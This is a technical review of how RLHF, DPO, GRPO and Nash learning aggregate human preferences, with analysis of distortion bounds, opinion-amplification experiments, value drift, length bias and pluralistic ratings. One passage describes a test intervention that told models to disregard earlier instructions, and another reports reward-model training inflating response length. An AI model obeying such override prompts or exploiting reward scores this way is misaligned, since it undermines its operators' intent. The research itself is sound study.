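The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same total to the objective for every policy, so they don't affect training. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy. Training therefore maximises the average score plus the entropy, each with a weight of 1.

Applying the entropy bonus directly made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each next word is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, and the reward model had never learned to give gibberish low scores. Xiao and colleagues then restricted the bonus to responses that the base policy finds reasonably likely, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

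Tests of this conditional version measured the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's within pairs of responses, where zero would be a perfect match. In Llama 2, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57. In OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68, but in that run the learned scores had been multiplied by ten, which made the target far more lopsided than the preferences the reward model had learned. Without that multiplication, the best OPT figure was 0.89, down from 1.17.

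The improvement had drawbacks in the Llama 2 run that reached 1.57. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average response grew from 108 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 254. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the outputs became less varied by this measure, although the method is meant to protect variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the restriction to likely responses may be responsible.

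A policy can also match the reward model without matching the annotators. In the A, B, C example, an exact preference-matching policy would answer A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. Yet 60% of the annotators rank A first, and none rank C first.

Another difficulty with exact preference matching is that it favors answers that can be worded in more ways. Suppose a base policy recommends tea half the time, always in the same sentence, and coffee half the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings. All the sentences have the same score. Standard RLHF leaves the split between tea and coffee at 50/50. Exact preference matching gives every sentence the same probability, so the model recommends coffee 99.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues treat the base policy's probabilities as a source of bias, but those probabilities also stop the number of wordings from deciding the answer.

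This example also weakens their evidence about starting points. The tea sentence is 1,000 times as likely as any one coffee sentence, even though the base policy is equally likely to favor either drink. Extreme ratios between individual responses therefore don't show that the base policy strongly favors one opinion over another.

### How much benefit users lose

Even a model that reproduces the annotators' split exactly may not serve them well, because some people may care much more than others. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with Bradley-Terry noise. They measure the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect,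 and a distortion of 5 means that some population gets only a fifth of the average value it could have had.

Suppose 80% of users value response y at 0.1 and its rival at 0, while the other 20% value the rival at 1.0 and y at 0. The average value is 0.08 for y and 0.20 for the rival, so the rival is better by 0.12. At a choice sharpness η of 10, the share of comparisons that y wins is

0.8 · σ(10 · 0.1) + 0.2 · σ(−10 · 1.0) = 0.8 · 0.731 + 0.2 · 0.00005 ≈ 58%

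A model trained with RLHF without a KL penalty would then always answer y, and users would get 0.08 on average when they could have had 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. With an even base policy and a β of 10, the model would answer y 97% of the time and the ratio would be about 2.4, while a β of 1 would give a ratio of about 1.5.

Less reliable annotators would have given a better result. At an η of 1, the 80% choose almost at random because they hardly care, while the 20% still lean clearly towards the rival, which wins 53% of comparisons. The rival keeps its majority until η reaches about 5. Noise in people's choices carries information about how strongly they feel, and that information fades as their choices become more consistent.

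### The bounds

The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out for large differences, so in a vote count a strong preference weighs less than its size would warrant. Gölz and colleagues' central quantity compares the curve's slope at zero with its average slope from 0 to η:

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is close to η/2. They prove the following bounds, which assume unlimited comparisons and are stated here for large η.

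| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about η and about η²/4 | At least exponential in η, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Best possible guarantee from one comparison per user | About η/2 | About η/2 |

The last row means that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 95.2% value the special one at 0 and the rest at 0.01. At an η of 10, users split 50/50 on every pair of responses. The special response is worth five times as much on average as any other, but the comparisons can't be used to identify it. If there are many responses, a training method can find it only by luck.

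Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this best possible guarantee. The proof is short. For any two values u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η · (u/4 − s · v)

where s is the curve's average slope between 0 and η. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average value. Averaging the inequality over those comparisons therefore gives 0 ≤ (Nash policy's average value)/4 − s · (best average value). It follows that the best average value is at most 1/(4s) times the Nash policy's, and 1/(4s) equals D(η).

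For RLHF without a KL limit, the corresponding argument uses the inequality twice, so the upper bound is D(η) squared. At an η of 10, Nash learning is guaranteed to achieve at least a fifth of the best average value, but RLHF is guaranteed only a twenty-fifth. RLHF's true worst case may be better, since its upper and lower bounds differ.

RLHF can do far worse with a KL limit, because the best response may be out of reach, leaving the model only the others. This example adds numbers to Gölz and colleagues' construction for an η of 10. An excellent answer is worth 1 and a decent answer 0.1 to almost everyone. A niche answer is worth 1 to one user in 5,000 and nothing to anybody else. That one user gets nothing from the other two answers.

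The niche answer wins 0.0245% of comparisons against the excellent answer, and the decent answer wins 0.0223%. If nearly all comparisons involve the excellent answer, the niche answer therefore gets a higher score than the decent one. If the base policy also almost never produces the excellent answer, and the KL limit lets training move probability freely between the other two, RLHF trains the model to give the niche answer, even though its average value is about 1/500 of the decent one's.

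### How much weight the worst cases deserve

That construction is fragile. The niche answer overtakes the decent one only if each makes up less than about one in 20,000 of the responses people compare, even though the base policy produces almost nothing but these two answers. Detecting the difference in their win rates would take millions of comparisons on a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the base policy gives. They leave open what happens when the two distributions match.

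In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze this mismatch in more detail for RLHF with clipped rewards, which are scores capped in size. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the exponential bound is best read as a warning about one kind of data collection.

The bounds also look less alarming at plausible values of η. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which corresponds to an η of about 4.6. At that value, the guarantee for Nash learning is 2.34, and the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is about 5.5. In the 80/20 example, an η of 4.6 is just low enough for the better response to win.

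Measured losses can be much smaller still. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and held out other ratings to measure the benefit. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended texts, and the experiment doesn't show how RLHF would do with a chatbot. Brodkey and colleagues also point out that the guarantee for the population as a whole doesn't extend to groups within it.

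### Whether average benefit is the right goal

Someone who believes in equal votes could accept this mathematics and still deny that RLHF made a mistake in the 80/20 example, since four in five users preferred y and y won. Calling this result a loss assumes that one person's 1.0 can be compared with another's 0.1, and that strong feelings should count for more. In politics, many people reject the second assumption, partly because it would reward those who exaggerate.

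The ratio also has a technical weakness, because it depends on where zero is set. If both responses were worth an extra 0.5 to everyone, perhaps because either would answer the question, the averages would be 0.58 and 0.70. The comparisons would come out the same, and users would still lose 0.12 on average, but the ratio would drop from 2.5 to 1.2.

Other critics think a high average is too weak a standard. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together instead of adding them, ranks the first higher. Gölz and colleagues themselves describe high average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population, though a defender of equal votes would dispute that it is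 necessary.

Whether collapse is a fault also depends on the goal. In the 80/20 example, a model that answered in proportion to the comparisons, 58% to 42%, would give users an average benefit of 0.13. That is better than always answering y, but worse than always giving the rival answer, which would yield 0.20. The model with the highest average benefit in this example therefore gives a single answer every time, and RLHF picks the wrong one. If the goal were proportionality instead, collapse to either answer would be a failure.

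## Experiments that vary the share of each group's opinions

Suppose that 60% of the opinions in a training set come from one group. In theory, a model trained to the exact optimum would express that group's view 60% of the time under SFT, which reproduces the proportions in its examples. The figure would be 98% under DPO with an optimisation strength β of 10, if the model initially favoured neither view, and 100% under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues ran all three methods with these settings, using GRPO for reinforcement learning. (They write the DPO setting as β = 0.1 because their β is the inverse of the optimisation strength.) On questions covered in training, their models usually exaggerated the larger group's share, but the exaggeration after DPO and GRPO was smaller than the theory predicts.

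### Eleven mixtures and five training sequences

The opinions come from OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US adults. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans (including people who lean towards either party), college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

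The researchers trained the models on half of the questions in each set, using 25 rewordings of each question. They tested the models on the original wording of these "covered" questions and on the other half, the "uncovered" ones. In a 60% Democratic training set, 60% of the examples use the Democrats' most common answer and the rest use the Republicans'. Under SFT, the model imitates these answers. Under DPO, every preference pair contains both groups' answers, and the mixture determines how often each is preferred. Under GRPO, a random draw with the same odds decides which answer is rewarded each time a question comes up.

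The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every training sequence started with SFT because the base models chose the first option on at least about 95% of the questions. The five sequences were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. Only the last stage of each sequence used the varied mixture. Earlier stages used a 50/50 mixture so that the last stage began from a model with little leaning either way.

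### How much the models exaggerated

After SFT on a 60% Democratic mixture, Llama gave the Democrats' answer on 72% of the covered party questions, excluding the few where it gave neither group's answer. Its agreement score is therefore 0.72, and its amplification is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The table gives average amplification in points, calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores for each model and pair of groups. The averages cover eight mixtures, from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. A model that always gave the larger group's opinion would score 25, one that matched every mixture exactly would score 0, and one that split its answers evenly regardless of the mixture would score −25.

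| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| All sequences | 11.6 | −7.7 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and sequence. It also appeared when the researchers tested the models on the training examples themselves, so rewording the test questions doesn't explain it. It persisted when they added five times as many general-knowledge examples to the SFT data, when they started from instruction-tuned models, and when they updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set.

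On questions not covered in training, the models still moved towards whichever group supplied more of the answers, but by less than the mixture changed. Most of the movement came between mixtures of 30% and 70%, after which it levelled off. The average score was about −3 for party and −15 for education. Perhaps people's answers to different questions are more closely linked by party than by education, which would give a model more to generalise from.

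The order of the stages also mattered. DPO concentrates a model's probability on so few answers that its samples are nearly all alike, which gives GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why GRPO after DPO produced the least amplification. DPO doesn't depend on varied samples, so it still amplified strongly when it came last.

GRPO after DPO scored low on amplification mainly because the model learned little from the last stage, not because it reproduced the mixture faithfully. This sequence needed an 80% Democratic mixture to bring Llama to an agreement score of 0.74, while SFT followed by DPO slightly exceeded that score with 60%. When the final religion mixture contained no evangelical answers, the model still sided with evangelicals 15% of the time.

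### Whether the exaggeration comes from the scoring

The agreement score counts only the answer to which a model gives the highest probability. If 60% of the training opinions favored one answer and 40% the other, a model that reproduced this split on every question would therefore score 1, the same as a model that always gave the majority answer a probability of 100%.

To check whether the scoring had caused the amplification, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. They measured how far a model's distribution of answers was from each group's distribution in the survey, and rescaled the difference between the two distances so that 0.5 means the model is equally far from both groups. Amplification shrank for every sequence, most for SFT, but remained positive on average. They conclude that the scoring did not cause it.

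The check is weaker than it looks because it compares the model with the groups' survey answers, not with the training mixture. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. The training set represents each group by its most common answer, so a 60% Democratic mixture contains the first option 60% of the time. A model that reproduced this mixture exactly would be 5 points from the Democrats' survey answers and 15 from the Republicans'. Its rescaled score would be 1, an apparent amplification of 40 points. Liu and colleagues note that the two parties' answers are this similar on many of the questions.

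Their figures on confidence are more informative. Confidence is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. After training on a 50/50 mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 for SFT and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO. On a question with two options, those values correspond to splits of roughly 78/22 and 95/5.

As a rough estimate, if Llama drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, its agreement would fall from 0.72 to about 0.63 after SFT, but only from 0.75 to about 0.73 after SFT and DPO. This assumes that all the questions had two options and that the models kept these splits at a 60% mixture. The objection therefore explains most of the amplification under SFT alone, where the theory predicts none, and little of it under DPO. Users of a model that always gives its likeliest answer would still see the larger figures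 in both cases.

### Reasoning before answering

Amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. For this version, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a short chain of reasoning in support of each training answer, and used these chains in SFT and DPO. The models wrote their own chains during GRPO. Agreement was almost proportional to the training mixture, but fell slightly short of it in the two sequences that ended with DPO. The models' answers to uncovered questions also changed less with the mixture.

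The models still learned a leaning, and after the reasoning they put nearly all their probability on one option. The choice between the groups' answers must therefore happen during the reasoning. A possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the most likely opening words of a chain of reasoning need not belong to the larger group's answer, whereas a model answering directly always gives the most likely option.

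### Removing a leaning

Liu and colleagues tested whether a developer could use balanced data to correct a model that favours one group. They used 11 versions of Llama. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on different data mixtures, the versions' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

After a second round of SFT, every model, whatever its starting point, reached equal agreement with the two parties when each party supplied between 40% and 60% of the final mixture. DPO on a balanced mixture left models close to where they had started. The model first trained only on Republican answers reached a roughly neutral position when 70% of the DPO preferences were Democratic.

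GRPO could not move that version to neutral, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. This is probably because a model that always gives the Republican answer never samples a Democratic one to reward. Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO were generally the worst at removing a leaning. With GRPO last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions did not reach equal agreement at any final mixture.

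The methods that followed the new data most reliably, SFT and SFT followed by DPO, also exaggerated it most. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step and was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. The study doesn't show whether DPO with larger steps would have overwritten more.

Two models with the same leaning can also differ in how easily an intervention changes their answers. Liu and colleagues measured this with a flip rate, the share of a model's answers matching its favoured group that switch to the other group's answer after an intervention. One intervention told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and choose the opposing answer. This flipped 33% to 38% of these answers, depending on the base model, when the first SFT stage had been balanced, and 5% to 17% when that stage had given the model a clear leaning.

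Another intervention halved the change that the last training stage had made to the model's parameters. This flipped 1% of answers in two-stage versions of Llama that had leaned Democratic throughout, and 59% in versions that had leaned Republican after the first stage and Democratic after the second. An auditor who compared only the models' answers before this modest change couldn't have told the two kinds apart.

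### Passing a leaning to other models

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama versions with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets that contain no survey opinions: general knowledge, school arithmetic, and sentences with a missing noun. The researchers then trained three smaller models on these answers.

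Students of teachers with opposite leanings differed slightly in their own leanings. The gap in agreement averaged 63 points between the teachers. Between their students, it averaged 1.5 to 5.6 points on the covered questions and 1.0 to 3.8 on the uncovered ones, depending on the student model. The gap was positive for every kind of task, including arithmetic with free-form answers. The gap on the covered questions was largest for the OLMo student, which belongs to a different model family from its Llama teachers. The effect is small, but filtering the training data for political content would not remove it, because the data contained no political content.

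### Opinions or option numbers

The most serious limit of the study is that the models may have learned which option numbers to choose rather than the opinions those options expressed. During training, each answer was the number of an option. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options at test time, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so that a model trained on more Democratic answers sided with Democrats less. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect slightly after SFT and much more after the other methods. Rewording the instructions changed little.

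So the models had largely learned which number to give for a question rather than which opinion to hold. Liu and colleagues point out that released instruction-tuned models are also sensitive to option order. The experiment still shows that training can exaggerate an imbalance in its examples, but it is much weaker evidence about a model's values. A general tendency to choose high or low numbers might even explain some of the shift on uncovered questions. In the religion set, for instance, the evangelicals' answer had the higher number on 67% of covered questions, so a model could learn such a tendency.

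Using each group's most common answer to represent the whole group also exaggerates the majority's view. In the example where 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first option, a population that is 60% Democratic would choose it 51% of the time, but it makes up 60% of the answers in the training set. The minority's view is therefore underrepresented before training begins, and the amplification score doesn't include this effect.

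### When training sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of option numbers by letting models answer in their own words. They asked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, saved at intervals during training, 550 questions on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

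Most of the change came early in SFT. The researchers compared two popular training sets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which a language model generated from a small set of human-written examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the three-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training, while Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points. Each set's own answers leaned the same way. In the samples the researchers examined, 72% of WildChat conversations on these topics were neutral, often because the chatbot refused to take a position, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The people who compiled these sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to instil opinions on immigration.

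Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal or absent, which is a little too strong. In one set of results, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, and by 27 points under SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use the base policy. Most other shifts were below 15 points.

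This happened because the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets usually took nearly the same stance. They differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, so the labels contained little information about values.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and always labelled the same side as preferred. DPO on these pairs raised the WildChat-trained Llama's support for abortion by 84 points. When the researchers swapped the labels, DPO raised the model's opposition by 90 points. Preference training can evidently change a model's stance when the paired responses differ in stance.

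The other algorithms moved that model less, and PPO hardly moved it at all. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, but its learning rate was also a twentieth of DPO's. PPO did not always preserve what SFT had taught. In the results for Alpaca-trained models, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. The paper lists identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, presumably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model shifted by 54 points.

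### Small preferences for length become large ones

If most preference pairs differ in style, preference training should mainly change style, and the change can be large. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. In the parts on general topics, science and programming, the preferred response was on average 9% to 19% longer than the rejected one.

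Wang and colleagues fitted a reward model to these three parts and used it to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with reinforcement learning. On three benchmarks, the language model's responses became 238% to 279% longer. On one of them, the average rose from 3,790 characters to 13,133, whereas preferred responses in the training data averaged about 1,800 to 2,300. The reward model had learned to score longer responses slightly higher, and the language model's score kept rising as its responses grew far longer than those in the comparisons. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, the language model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing.

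Wang and colleagues fitted a second reward model to the multilingual part of the data, where preferred responses were only 4% longer than rejected ones. The language model trained with it wrote responses of about the same length as before. But the preferred responses had more than three times as many headings as the rejected ones, and the language model's use of headings rose by between 43% and 117%. The comparison with the first reward model isn't a clean experiment, because the languages, annotators and prompts also differed.

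Whether the extra length was a fault is debatable. The model that wrote the long responses also scored best on all three benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues think that beginners may welcome the additional explanation. Still, the annotators' preference for responses that were a tenth longer does not show that they wanted responses more than three times as long.

### Whether opposed values cancel out

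These findings suggest that when groups with opposed values share some tastes in style, pooling their labels may cancel the values and reinforce the style, though none of the three studies tests this directly. In an invented example, two equally large groups compare pairs of responses. On pairs that differ only in political stance, 90% of one group and 10% of the other choose the first response. The pooled split is 50/50, so the score gap is zero and no amount of training against the score changes the model's stance. On pairs that differ only in length, 55% of each group choose the longer response. If the base model is equally likely to give either response, an optimisation strength β of 10 (0.1 in Liu and colleagues' notation) raises those 55-to-45 odds to the tenth power, and the trained model gives the longer response 88% of the time.

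The groups' preferences cancel only if the groups are nearly equal in size. If the first group makes up 60% of annotators, the pooled split on stance is 58/42, and the same training makes the model take that group's side 96% of the time, which is close to preference collapse. The hypothesis therefore predicts that preferences will cancel on evenly divided questions and that the majority's preference will be amplified on uneven ones.

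If the groups' preferences cancelled out, the model would keep its earlier leaning rather than become neutral. Liu and colleagues' results fit this prediction, because DPO on a balanced mixture left models close to the leaning they already had. A model's stance would then depend largely on its pretraining and on whoever supplied the SFT examples.

The other two studies give less support than they might seem to. Cancellation requires pairs that differ in stance and annotators who disagree about them. Most of the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues examined hardly differed in stance, so there was little to cancel. In addition, GPT-4 rather than groups of people labelled one of their two datasets. Wang and colleagues discarded comparisons on which annotators disagreed strongly, along with outlying ratings on the rest. This filtering could produce a similar result without cancellation, because it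 removes contested cases before training and keeps the tastes that annotators share.

A direct test would collect labels from two opposed groups on pairs of responses that differ in both stance and length, and vary each group's share of the data. If the hypothesis is right, the model's responses would grow longer whatever the shares, while its stance would shift unless the shares were nearly equal.

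## Experiments with ratings from real demographic groups

Liu and colleagues represented each group by its most common survey answer, which hides any disagreement within the group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, instead asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses, and trained models on the ratings. Models trained on different groups' ratings differed slightly. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference, though probably not for the reason they give.

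### How the groups' ratings differed

Each participant rated five responses on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The study collected 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a seven-billion-parameter model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Everyone rated responses from the same pool of 1,761, so the groups judged the same range of topics.

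About three people rated each response, and their ratings on any given dimension differed 85% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings. Three people who chose points on the scale at random would differ 96% of the time.

Ali and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

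| Group | Compared with | Dimension | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

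The paper describes the first result as men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 gives a comparable man a 45% chance. If a White participant has a 50% chance of finding a response emotionally aware, a comparable Black participant has a 59% chance. These differences are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The regressions estimated 70 effects, and chance alone would make fewer than one of them significant at the 1% level on average. All seven effects in the table reach roughly that level. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any dimension.

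### Models trained on one group's ratings

In the first training experiment, Ali and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, using equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They used DPO, treating the response with the better rating as the preferred one. They ran every experiment on seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and judged emotional awareness as present or absent.

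Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black annotators'. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a yes or no for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more yeses in every 100 answers.

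The groups must have ordered some responses differently or differed in how often they gave two responses the same rating, but the paper doesn't establish which. Their different rating levels alone don't explain these results. If women had rated every response one point more toxic than men did, the order of the responses would have been the same, and DPO would have learned the same thing from both groups.

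Disagreement within each group was also large. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that people agree no more than chance would predict. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men, so women disagreed with each other about 62% as much as chance would predict. A model trained on women's ratings therefore also combines the ratings of people who often disagree. Alpha can't show how much of that disagreement comes from settled views and how much from inattention or indecision.

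The comparison between groups is harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85% on average. Random errors would mostly cancel out over many answers, but GPT-4o-mini's scores may match some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found this kind of bias in content moderation. When it profiled language models on three datasets and compared them with annotators from a fourth, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When the profile and the annotators came from the same dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model.

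So the lower score of the models trained on Black participants' ratings doesn't show that Black users would find those models less emotionally aware, and they might even find them more so. The study didn't test this, because it didn't ask participants from each group to rate the trained models' answers.

Ali and colleagues also found that training on one group's toxicity ratings rather than another's had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and that training on one group's emotional awareness ratings rather than another's had no significant effect on toxicity (p-values from 0.50 to 0.88). They conclude that a group's preferences affect only the dimension that its members rated.

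This conclusion holds only for differences between groups. In a later experiment, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068 compared with the untrained models, almost as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. Training on emotional awareness ratings alone lowered toxicity by about 0.146. Training on one dimension therefore changed the other considerably, but by about the same amount whichever group had supplied the ratings.

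The experiment confirms that ratings from different real groups can produce different models, which most effects of pooling require. But it doesn't compare the group models with a pooled model trained on the same amount of data, so it can't show whether pooling amplifies one group's preferences or produces a model in between.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

Another experiment combined the ratings of all the participants and varied the method for handling disagreements about a response's toxicity. The number of labels in the table follows from the size of the dataset, and the last column shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

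| Method | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and inclusive methods make models safer.

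Keeping every rating could have worked better partly because it gives the model about three times as many labels to learn from. The amount of data probably explains much of the poor result for unanimous cases, which had less than a twentieth as many labels. But it can't explain why averaging did so much better than majority vote, since both produce one label per response. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, and the difference was not significant.

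The success of averaging is a problem for the paper's interpretation, because averaging doesn't preserve disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average to 3, and so do three ratings of 3. Averaging does preserve the information that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1, and it reduces the effect of any one careless rating.

When no rating has a majority, majority vote works the same way as using one rater's rating. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 4, for example, the researchers' rule picks one of the three ratings at random. The same happens whenever a response has two raters and they disagree. With so few raters and five possible ratings, such ties must have been common, which would explain why majority vote barely beat a single rater. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to majority votes between two responses, the kind that leads to the Copeland rule in theory, because those votes have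 only two options and fewer ties.

Lower toxicity is also a different goal from fair representation. A model that politely declined every request would have almost no toxicity, but it would represent nobody's view of a good answer. Giving due weight to people who see little harm in blunt language might well make a model score as more toxic. The experiment measures how effectively each method taught the models to meet one goal the researchers chose, lower toxicity, according to one scorer. None of the tests checked whether the models still reflected the views of outvoted participants.

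The choice of models also limits the results. All seven were uncensored, so their toxicity could fall further than an ordinary chatbot's could. Two of them scored around 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%.

Keeping every rating can be harmful if many are mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a version of DPO that estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on a standard chatbot benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. But such a method can also give less weight to careful annotators with unusual values, and a higher average win rate doesn't show whether this happened.

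Developers can separate the two cases if they know which group each annotator belongs to. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators who sometimes labelled items at random, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items received five labels, so the minority supplied about one label per item. As the groups disagreed about more of the items, majority vote and four other, more sophisticated methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view but remained accurate about the majority's.

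The simulation's new method estimates each annotator's reliability and a separate correct label for each group. It recovered most of both groups' views, and its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% when the average rate of random labelling rose from 0 to 25%. The method assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they tried. Ali and colleagues' alphas of 0.33 to 0.44 suggest that this assumption is far from true for women, liberals or Black participants.

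### Finer and coarser scales

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that developers of major open-source RLHF projects usually reduce annotators' graded judgments to two or three levels. The training loss then in effect averages these coarser labels.

Ali and colleagues tested how using fewer points on the rating scale affects training to reduce toxicity. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198. The five-point scale lowered toxicity 22% more than the binary one, a significant difference (p = 0.0141). They call the advantage of five points over three marginal but report almost the same p-value for it, so either the description or the p-value is probably wrong.

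The researchers created the shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, so nobody in the study used them directly. The binary version has less data because they dropped the neutral ratings. People who had only two options might also have put the cutoff between them in a different place.

The five-point scale probably helped by breaking ties, since the DPO loss in the paper uses only which of two responses was rated higher and ignores the size of the gap. Responses rated "agree" and "strongly agree" form a preference pair on the five-point scale but are tied on the other two. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that methods which do use the size of the gap usually add a margin or a scaling factor to a loss designed for binary choices, without modeling how people produce graded ratings. They propose a reward model based on ordinal regression, a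 statistical method for ordered categories.

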